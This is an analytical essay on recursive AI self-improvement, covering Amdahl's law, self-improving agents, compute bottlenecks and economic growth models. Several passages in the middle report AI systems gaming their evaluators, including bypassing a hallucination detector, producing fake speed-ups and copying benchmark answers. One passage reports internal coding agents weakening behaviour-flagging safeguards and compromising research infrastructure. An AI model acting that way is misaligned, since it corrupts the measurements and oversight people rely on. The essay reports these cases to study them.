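At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while people only supervise. The index weights tasks by human working time, according to The Rundown AI. By August, none of the measured work had reached AL5, but more than 90% was at the level of collaboration or above.

The jump from 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate the change in ability. If much of the work was just below the threshold for "leads", a modest improvement could have moved a large part of it above the threshold. Using Claude as a rater adds more uncertainty. If it were consistently too generous, it would inflate the 26% but distort the trend less.

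Fist and colleagues interpret the July 2026 letter from employees of frontier companies as claiming that those companies are close to fully automating AI research. In November, however, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. Epoch AI does not build frontier models, so its tasks differ from those at Anthropic or OpenAI, but both kinds of task require carrying a loosely defined job through to a usable result.

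### Amdahl's law

The tasks left to people limit how much the automated tasks can speed up research. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the limit:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, s is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole project becomes. Suppose a project takes ten hours, and AI does nine hours of the work instantly. The project now takes one hour, so it is ten times faster, and better AI can't speed it up further unless it also shortens the remaining hour. If AI instead does the nine hours of work ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 hours and is only 5.3 times faster.

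| Work left at human speed | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 74% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 1% | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times |

The top row corresponds to Anthropic's figure. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no human time, and nothing else got faster, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with most of the rest. If it doubled the speed of another 64% of the work and left the remaining 10% unchanged, research would be 2.4 times as fast. These figures assume that everyone whose work AI takes over can move to the tasks that remain. The gain would be smaller at a company where hundreds of researchers end up waiting for a few leaders to choose a direction.

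CSET describes a possible future in which AI at first makes research perhaps 20% more productive, then ten, a hundred and eventually a thousand times as productive as it takes over more of the work. This is one of four models from the workshop, and CSET does not present it as a forecast. By Amdahl's law, AI must take over at least a sixth of the work for a 20% gain, 90% for a tenfold gain, 99% for a hundredfold gain and 99.9% for a thousandfold gain. At that last stage, for research that used to take people a thousand hours, they would have to do their part in an hour or less.

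If AI's growth rate rose in proportion to the speed of research, going from 1% a day to 100%, as in the illustration, would require a hundredfold speed-up, and reaching 1000% a day would require a thousandfold one. Even a company that automated 95% of its research would be limited to a twentyfold speed-up, because the remaining 5% would take as long as before.

People who expect an explosion reply that AI will soon automate the remaining tasks too. Once research runs ten times faster, some of the extra research can go into automating the last 10%. This works if the last tasks are harder versions of those that AI already does. Some sceptics at the workshop thought the last tasks were different in kind, because AI has so far taken over work that is unusually easy to define, describe and check. In that case, faster progress only means that researchers reach the next obstacle sooner. CSET doubts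 that evidence can settle this in advance, since each side can explain away results that favour the other.

OpenAI's figures do not fully fit either view. Serving code is easier to test than a research idea, because it either works or fails and engineers can measure its speed. Agents' success rate on it is still only 25%, so how easily a task can be checked does not fully predict whether agents can do it.

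Another of CSET's models, the "expanding pie", assumes that automation creates new work for people. If AI makes 90% of the original work instant, but people must spend another 10% of the original time checking the results, the maximum speed-up falls from ten times to five. OpenAI's work in mathematics shows how this extra work can arise. On 6 October 2026 the company released a large set of AI-generated results. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

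However, Amdahl's law gives the limit on the speedup only for a fixed list of tasks in fixed proportions, and a company can change its research process. If people are slow at choosing promising experiments, for example, the company could have agents try many more unpromising ones, provided it has enough chips.

### Systems that improve parts of themselves

Amdahl's law also leaves out the recursive part of the argument, in which the AI that does the work keeps getting better at it. Researchers have built small self-improvement loops to see whether this happens. A fair test would give the original system and the improved one the same starting point and resources, then compare how well each makes the next improvement.

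虎嗅网 divides the path to open-ended recursive self-improvement into four stages. In the first, a system makes improvements that last. In the second, it proposes, tests and adopts them by itself. In the third, it becomes better at improving. In the fourth, the gains continue on unfamiliar tasks with fixed resources, and the system remains under human control. The site finds public evidence for the first two stages but not enough for the third.

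Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the example closest to the production of frontier models. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and an evolutionary algorithm selects which to develop further. The blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 ("Capybara in Silicon Valley") reports in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026) that AlphaEvolve made one important matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%.

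Amdahl's law explains why the total saving was only 1%. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so this one must have accounted for only about 5% of training time, and even an instant version would have saved no more than that. Gemini did help to speed up Gemini's training, but a shorter training run does not show whether the next Gemini was better at finding such savings. If every round saved another 1%, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time.

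The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which must prove that a change is beneficial before making it, it tries each change and measures the result. In each round, one agent reads its source code and the records of its failures, then writes a new version of itself. The new version takes a programming test and joins the archive if it works. The archive also keeps some low-scoring versions because their descendants sometimes turn out best.

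On SWE-bench, a test that uses real problems from software projects, a self-improving agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. In a comparison in 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the agent that made the changes stayed fixed, and the SWE-bench score reached only 39%. Measured from the same 20%, 19 of the 30 points gained were possible with a fixed agent making the changes, and the other 11 depended on improving that agent too.

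This is evidence of recursion, partly because editing one's own code is itself a programming task. It is weaker evidence of acceleration, because Sunehag's criterion requires each comparable gain to take less work than the last, and a higher final score does not establish that. The changes also affected only the code around the language model, such as its editing tools and the way it handled long texts.

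*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) has a similar design, with one agent that both performs the tasks and rewrites its own code. Its score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the same test. The paper justifies this design by the hope that better coding will carry over into later rounds and compound. The gain is consistent with that hope, but an improver that stayed the same throughout might have produced much of it too.

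In July 2026, the start-up Weco presented AIDE², which Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) describes as the first experimental evidence that RSI works. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which does machine-learning research. The system ran for eight days without human help and completed 100 rounds. It rejected about 90% of the proposed changes and kept seven successively better versions of the inner agent. On three benchmarks it had not seen, the final version beat one that Weco's engineers had tuned by hand for two years.

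Weco then tested for recursion by using an improved version as the outer agent. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 explains that this agent made progress sooner but did not end up with a better result. Weco therefore claimed only Level 1 on its own scale, where self-improvement is more cost-effective than human engineering. Level 2 requires the improved agent to be better at making improvements, and Level 3 requires progress to keep speeding up on the same budget.

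By Sunehag's standard, reaching the same point with less work would count as a recursive gain for that one step. An explosion requires such gains to continue, and here they stopped at the same ceiling. One possible reason is that changing an agent's code can improve its performance only up to a limit set by its language model. In that case, the loop might go further if it could also train the model, but each round would require far more compute.

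In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an open-source project from 2026, an AI agent tries to improve the training of a very small language model. The agent edits the training code, runs a short experiment and keeps the edit if the model predicts text better. The edits improve the small model's training recipe, but the agent itself stays the same. Autoresearch is therefore automated research but not recursive self-improvement, unless someone uses its discoveries to train a better agent and tests whether that agent finds further improvements more easily.

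### Why the scoring of results limits the loop

All these systems need a quick, automatic way to tell a better version from a worse one. The only requirement for using Weco's optimisation tool, according to its documentation, is that the user can "express 'better' as a number". This is easy for the speed of a program but much harder for the value of a research direction, which may become clear only after months of further work.

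A fixed test can also limit self-improvement. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), self-improving agents slow down or stall once they have learned everything their evaluator can distinguish. For example, if two versions both pass every test, there is no basis for choosing the better one. Researchers at Cambridge, with collaborators from NVIDIA and Flower Labs, have developed a method intended to avoid this limit.

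An agent may find ways to raise its score without doing the task better long before it reaches the ceiling. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that wrote and revised its own rules of thumb. It won a national tournament of a space-battle game, and won again the next year after the organisers changed the game's rules. But according to 虎嗅网, one of EURISKO's rules added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a discovery. That rule's usefulness score rose almost to the maximum, although it had discovered nothing.

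Modern systems have done much the same. When the Darwin Gödel Machine was set to reduce hallucinations, or false statements, it sometimes bypassed the mechanism that detected them instead. Early versions of AIDE² produced many fake speed-ups on tasks involving code for AI chips. To limit such cheating, Weco hid from the agent the scores used to choose which versions survived, fixed the computing budget for each evaluation, and tested on several kinds of task. Cheating became less common but did not disappear.

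Carefully designed benchmarks have similar problems. SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming test, takes its tasks from real software projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are faulty, some because their tests are too strict. A self-improvement loop that used this benchmark could reward an agent for looking up answers and reject a change that made it better at programming.

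Even a small rate of such errors becomes serious when good ideas are rare. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 proposed changes are real improvements, and that the test accepts all of them, along with 5% of the other 90. About 31% of the accepted changes are then worthless. If progress becomes harder and only 2 in 100 proposals are real improvements, the worthless share rises to 71% under the same test. The loop therefore needs a stricter test to stay as reliable as before. In a recursive system, the worthless changes also become part of the agent that proposes the next round.

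When a system generates its own training material, its mistakes can build up even without cheating. R-Zero uses two copies of a language model, one to set problems and the other to solve them. The setter earns the highest reward when the solver succeeds about half the time, which keeps the problems at the edge of the solver's ability. This training raised a small model's average score on mathematics benchmarks by 6.5 points. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, however, the system's own answer labels got worse after several rounds and its performance fell.

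Inside a company, agents may also interfere with the systems that check them. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Other research continued, but reinforcement learning on those models had to wait for people to restore trust in the system.

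Better checks take more time and computing power. SEAL, a system from MIT, lets a model write its own plan for learning new information, including training examples and settings. After two rounds of reinforcement learning on these plans, the model's accuracy in one experiment rose from 32.7% to 47%. But to score a single plan, the researchers had to train the model on it and then test the result. The most convincing test of a new way to train frontier models is a full-sized training run.

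## Whether computing power limits the loop

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and automating the researchers does not supply more chips. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 1,000 small experiments a day, so each researcher can run one a day. The company then replaces them with a million AI researchers that think 50 times as fast. Each AI researcher can run only one experiment every 1,000 days, and between experiments it does as much thinking as a person would in 50,000 days, or 137 years. The AI researchers also run on chips, so unless the company buys more chips, it can no longer run all 1,000 daily experiments.

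With that much thinking behind each experiment, the AI researchers would presumably choose and design experiments far better than people do. Research would speed up, but perhaps by much less than the increase in labour. How much it speeds up depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

### Two formulas for research

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine into output. Here the output Y is the pace of progress in AI software, and the inputs are research labour L and experiment compute K. All three start at 1, so Y = 10 means ten times today's pace.

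The simpler formula is the Cobb-Douglas form:

Y = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute. Extra labour always speeds up research, but less than proportionally. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a γ of 0.45. With the same chips, ten times the labour then makes research 3.5 times as fast, and a million times the labour makes it 2,000 times as fast. Doubling the pace takes 3.5 times the labour. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) also guessed that a labour uplift of about 3.5 would double the overall pace of research.

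The discount is larger if AI speeds up only part of the labour. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labour, experiments also need compute, and some progress comes from larger training runs and spending on data.

The other standard formula has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), and it allows for a hard limit:

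Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight of compute, and ρ (rho, unrelated to the exponent p) determines how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. If ρ is above zero, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If ρ is below zero, they are complements, and progress has a ceiling however much labour the company adds.

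Tom Davidson works through an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), with ρ = −0.2, α = 0.5 and a fixed stock of chips. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, leaving only the compute term in the bracket. The pace therefore approaches 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5⁻⁵ = 32 times today's.

| Increase in labour | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
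|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 6 times | 3.9 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times | 4.9 times |
| 1 million times | 1,000 times | 24 times | 5.6 times |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 times | 5.7 times |

The ceiling limits the speed of AI progress, not the level AI can reach. Progress at 32 times today's pace would fit a decade of software advances into less than four months. That would still fall well short of the illustration, because if AI's growth rate rises in proportion to the speed of research, a company that starts at 1% a day could never exceed 32% a day. Reaching 100% a day would require a ρ of about −0.15 or higher, and reaching 1000% a day would require about −0.1 or higher.

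These thresholds assume that compute and labour have equal weight (α = 0.5). With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling rises from 32 times today's pace to about 410 times if α is 0.3, and falls to 6 times if α is 0.7. Forethought treats α as the less important parameter and keeps it at 0.5 throughout, which makes the figure of 32 look more definite than it is.

Sceptics have taken their values of ρ from the rest of the economy. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate for US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which would limit AI research to roughly six times its present speed. Other economic estimates run from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply limits of about 2 to 100 times the present speed. If AI research resembles any of these industries, an intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips would slow early, especially if new ideas also become harder to find.

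### Evidence from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how replaceable compute is, using data on AI companies' spending. They had 27 observations covering staff, wages, computation and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on the fact that computation became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, it should respond by buying far more compute per researcher. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, it should hardly change the mix. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, the CES formula implies

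ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

where H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope σ is the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). It is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

When Whitfill and Wu measured K as raw computation, σ was 2.58, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes. When they instead measured K as the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for frontier training, σ was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

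An invented example shows how the same spending can make computing power and labour look like either substitutes or complements. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of computation falls to a tenth, and a company buys 100 times as much research compute per employee. It has responded strongly to the lower price, so compute and labour look like substitutes. But suppose frontier training runs have also become 100 times larger. An experiment of near-frontier size now costs ten times as much, and the company still runs the same number per employee. It has not cut back on experiments despite the higher price, so experiments and labour look like complements.

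The answer therefore depends on whether researchers need experiments that grow along with the frontier. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. They note that if raw compute were the correct input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate, but doing so changed it drastically. However, the data for the raw-compute version are better. Because companies rarely publish their research compute, Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the evidence for complements is particularly weak.

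The two versions have very different implications for recursive self-improvement. If compute and labour are substitutes, AI labour could drive an intelligence explosion without more chips, provided that ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. If they are complements, an explosion requires each improvement in algorithms to make the next one so much easier that human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this condition fairly implausible.

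### Whether thinking can replace testing

Davidson's main reply to the sceptics is that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company, rather than the typical one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they address the effect of better researchers, which the manufacturing estimates leave out.

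Estimates of ρ also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that extra workers at first lack the equipment to be useful, but that firms eventually invent production methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might make this adjustment in days or weeks. That may be optimistic, because new research methods also need testing, which requires chips.

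With abundant labour, a company could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and make all the software on its chips more efficient. A washing-machine factory, by contrast, cannot test an idea on a machine a thousandth of the size. Davidson therefore thinks it implausible that the maximum speed is below ten times today's pace, and somewhat doubts that it is below thirty times. He concedes that a sceptic could still accept a low maximum, because nobody has measured it and his own view rests on reasoning and conversations with researchers.

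If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. Better software would therefore increase the supply of experiments as well as labour. Sceptics reply that useful experiments have to be close to the size of the largest training runs, and efficiency gains do not allow more runs of that size. A company with enough chips for 100 experiments, each using 1% of their combined capacity, can still run only 100 of that size after its algorithms improve.

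Davidson responds that if near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the previous decade, and it did not. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute during that time, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell sharply. This is a strong point against the strictest form of the bottleneck, but it depends on how much of the measured progress came from new ideas. If some of it came from the growth of the training runs themselves, the record is weaker evidence about a future in which they stop growing.

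Finally, Forethought argues that limited compute would stop the explosion only if every way of improving AI required a lot of it. If work on new architectures stalled for lack of chips, researchers could turn to improving training data or the software around a model.

Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that within this range compute would matter little in the early stages, when AI labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. This seems to understate the effect of compute. In the table, 1,000 times the labour makes research 32 times as fast if ρ is 0, but only 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. Both are large speed-ups, but an intelligence explosion would unfold quite differently at about a third of the speed.

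He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. He defined such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year without new hardware. The writer of Epoch AI's newsletter, who expects strong bottlenecks, puts the chance of software progress of that size at about 15%. Their estimates are closer than one would expect from their arguments. A 100,000-fold rise over a whole year would average only 3.2% a day, though the rate could be much higher for part of that time.

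### Gains that depend on scale or data

Some inventions help more in larger training runs, as the comparison of the transformer with the older LSTM showed. Epoch AI attributes most of the estimated gain of more than 20,000 times in that comparison to the transformer itself and to "Chinchilla rebalancing", a change in how companies divide computation between making a model larger and training it on more data. The other inventions in the study contributed little and helped about equally at every size.

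With a fixed stock of chips, companies could no longer gain efficiency by applying a few old inventions to ever larger models. Small experiments would also be an unreliable guide. Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Conversely, reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, but it became important for much larger models. A million AI researchers working only with small models might discard the best ideas.

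Better data could make computing power less of a bottleneck. Companies have replaced raw web text with filtered and machine-generated material, and they now spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. A writer at Epoch AI suspects that recent gains owe more to better data than to scale, because models improved without much growth in training compute. If so, AI researchers might keep improving models just by building better practice environments.

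However, a model's training compute can leave out the compute used to produce its training data. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the ability of a larger model called BERT with about 3% of the training compute, because it learned from BERT's outputs. The 3% does not include the compute used to train BERT. Such distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, but it does not by itself give a company a better model than its best one.

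The findings on scale have made the newsletter's writer think an explosion less likely, although he now believes that software has improved faster than earlier studies assumed, which points the other way. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees with the direction but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure progress over short periods. He illustrates this with invented numbers:

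- In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations. In 2026 it uses new algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the apparent efficiency gain is 3.3-fold.
- To remove the effect of scale, the company trains a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ operations. The old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match this smaller model, so the gain on fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

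In this example, scale inflates the growth rate by about a third. That correction is small compared with the one in the transformer case, where the estimate covers a hundred-million-fold increase in training compute. But Davidson's conclusion depends on a guess about how companies calculate their private figures, and it is less reassuring about public estimates that cover many years of growth in training runs.

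### What Anthropic has disclosed

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, but that compute was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Kaplan (2026) also published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

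Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, expects progress may speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. However, Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

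Kaplan's two claims are compatible because they concern different uses of chips. A company can make its final training runs more efficient while using more and more compute for the experiments it runs to find those improvements. The disclosure is evidence against the idea that recent progress came mainly from larger training runs, but it provides little evidence on whether research could continue at the same pace with a fixed supply of experiments.

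METR's assessment of Anthropic leaves a similar gap. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli argues that the true share is below half. When AI makes researchers more productive, each additional chip for experiments becomes more useful, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its research compute at the same time.

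In the Cobb-Douglas formula with γ at 0.45, tripling both labour and compute triples the pace of research, while tripling labour alone raises it only 1.8-fold. If something like this happened at Anthropic, its acceleration is evidence of what AI labour can do when the supply of chips is also growing. A software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth.

The leading companies can keep adding chips for now. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole, because other users still hold much of the supply. Within a few years, the top companies may hold such a large share that their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production. The loop would then be closer to the case where the number of chips is fixed, just when AI might be doing most of the research.

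### Friction inside laboratories

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that the loop would run unimpeded even with plentiful compute. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he argues that AI will become central to building AI, but that losses at each stage will make progress look more linear than exponential.

Some progress is lost because agents can automate only a narrow kind of research. They are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, whereas the best human researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. An agent that quickly makes the easy early gains may therefore still have most of the difficult work left to do.

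Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working in parallel, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Letting AI assign the tasks removes this limit, but copies of one model tend to propose similar solutions, so the ten-thousandth copy may mostly repeat what the others have tried. The basic production functions ignore this and treat each additional researcher as equally capable of new ideas.

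Lambert also expects people to keep fighting over resources. Many of the local improvements that agents make today use less than $1 million of computing a day, and he doubts that executives would hand over billions of dollars' worth of chips for unsupervised research. In a comment on an earlier Interconnects post, a reader who expects a rapid explosion answered a similar argument. The reader wrote that if AI researchers were making very fast progress, their efficiency gains would save far more compute than they used, so a company would have a strong reason to give them chips. That seems right if the gains are as large as the reader expects, which makes the fight over resources the weakest of Lambert's objections. Lambert replied that he thinks large multiples in research speed come from compute, not ability, which is also the point on which the two production functions differ.

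Lambert has since accepted part of the case for acceleration. *Lessons from Nathan Lambert*, a collection of quotations, quotes him in September 2026 as expecting experiment design and testing to become ten times faster soon, "but not hypothesis generation and intuition building". Ten times faster testing would still be a large change, though the steps that don't speed up would limit the gain for research as a whole, as Amdahl's law describes.

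### How to find out

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If companies with so little compute discovered new algorithms nearly as fast as Anthropic, compute would look less essential. But a company can match another's model without discovering anything new. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute, perhaps partly by training on the outputs of stronger models.

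A controlled experiment would be more informative. A company could randomly assign different amounts of compute to similar research teams, with the same access to AI agents, and measure how much each team improves a model. Small differences in compute budget would reveal little. In the table above, ten times the labour speeds up research by 3.2 times if ρ is 0 and by 2.8 times if it is −0.2, and chance could easily hide that difference. The gap would be easier to detect with a thousand times the labour, where the predicted speedups are 32 times and 10 times.

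A company could compare the two formulas by giving one team a thousandth of the usual chips, since nobody can easily give a team a thousand times as many good researchers. This would work because the gap between the two formulas' predictions depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. If that team made about a third as much progress as the Cobb-Douglas formula predicts, ρ would be near −0.2. The company would then have to train full-size models with each team's discoveries, since an idea that works only in small models should not count.

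Other tests would show how much progress depends on scale. Researchers could use much larger training runs to repeat the comparison of old and new architectures, and could vary the training data separately from the algorithms. Davidson wants AI companies to train models with their newest algorithms at the previous year's scale and publish the results. Only a few companies have enough chips for such tests near the frontier.

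Some useful evidence requires no new experiments. Anthropic proposed in September that AI companies report how they allocate their compute. If companies also published how they split it between experiments and final training runs in past years, economists could replace the assumption that research always gets a third as much compute as training, and re-estimate whether labour and experiments are substitutes or complements.

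## Whether each discovery makes the next one harder

Researchers usually make the easiest discoveries first, so each improvement in AI software may take more work than the last. But better software also lets the same chips run more AI systems that do research, because each one needs less computation. Progress speeds up only if this research labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding new improvements.

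Eth and Davidson give the example of a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the doublings instead require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, infinitely many fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

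### Jones's equation

Economists often describe this with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in the economy as a whole:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each one is.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the pace of progress depends on the number of researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating.

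The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort always brings the same percentage gain. If β is 1, the percentage gain from the same effort halves every time efficiency doubles.

If β is above 0 and the number of researchers is fixed, technology's growth rate keeps falling. Jones suggested that technology has grown steadily anyway because it also allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

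AI software could supply its own researchers much faster. If C is the computing power that runs AI researchers, the amount of AI labour is L = C × A, since doubling the efficiency doubles the number of researchers the chips can run. Ord puts this into Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kAᵖ from earlier, with

p = 1 + λ − β

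Each doubling of efficiency adds enough labour to multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, but the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

The same condition can be written using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In Eth and Davidson's example, r is about 0.6 if the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of efficiency, and about 1.7 if it rises by half.

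Ord uses the letter r for the exponent called p here. The exponent and the returns to research both have a threshold of 1, so confusing them does not change whether growth is predicted to accelerate, but it does change how fast. AI progress goes from 1% a day to 100% a day in 99 days if the exponent is 2, but takes at least twice as long if returns to research are 2.

Ord also points out that the equation describes an explosion of efficiency, or labour, and leaves out any rise in intelligence. He considers it something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that would help more.

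### From 1% to 100% a day

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's central estimate of r, based on progress in computer vision, is 1.2. If λ is 1, then β is 1/1.2, or 0.83, and p is about 1.17. If efficiency starts out growing 1% a day, it improves 64-fold in the first 300 days, but its growth rate only doubles, to 2%. The rate reaches 10% on day 540 and 100% on day 594, when efficiency is a trillion times its starting level. At today's estimated pace of sixfold a year, the same improvement would take more than 15 years.

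Reaching 1000% a day would take only another five and a half days, but in that time efficiency would have to rise another millionfold.

| Returns to research (r) | Exponent p if λ is 1 | Time from 1% to 100% a day | Gain in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | Never | – |
| 1 | 1 | Never | – |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 594 days | 10¹²-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 297 days | 1 million-fold |
| 2 | 1.5 | 198 days | 10,000-fold |
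| 4 | 1.75 | 132 days | 460-fold |
| Unlimited (β is 0) | 2 | 99 days | 100-fold |

The last row is the p = 2 path from earlier. It is an extreme case because, in this model, it requires that ideas never get harder to find and that AI researchers never duplicate one another's work.

A lower λ slows progress even if r stays the same. With r at 1.2 and λ at 0.5, the same acceleration takes 1,188 days and requires a gain of 10²⁴. Only the ratio of λ to β can be estimated from steady growth in the past, so even a perfect estimate of r would leave the speed of an explosion uncertain.

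If r is below 1, progress could still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and software efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency rises about 30-fold in less than a year. They compare this to the improvement that the best AI systems now get each year from software, hardware and spending combined.

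### Evidence from other fields

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The paper studied industries including semiconductors, where the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites its finding that semiconductor research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research.

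Thorstad gives similar evidence from other fields. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so each dollar contributed about half as much to growth.

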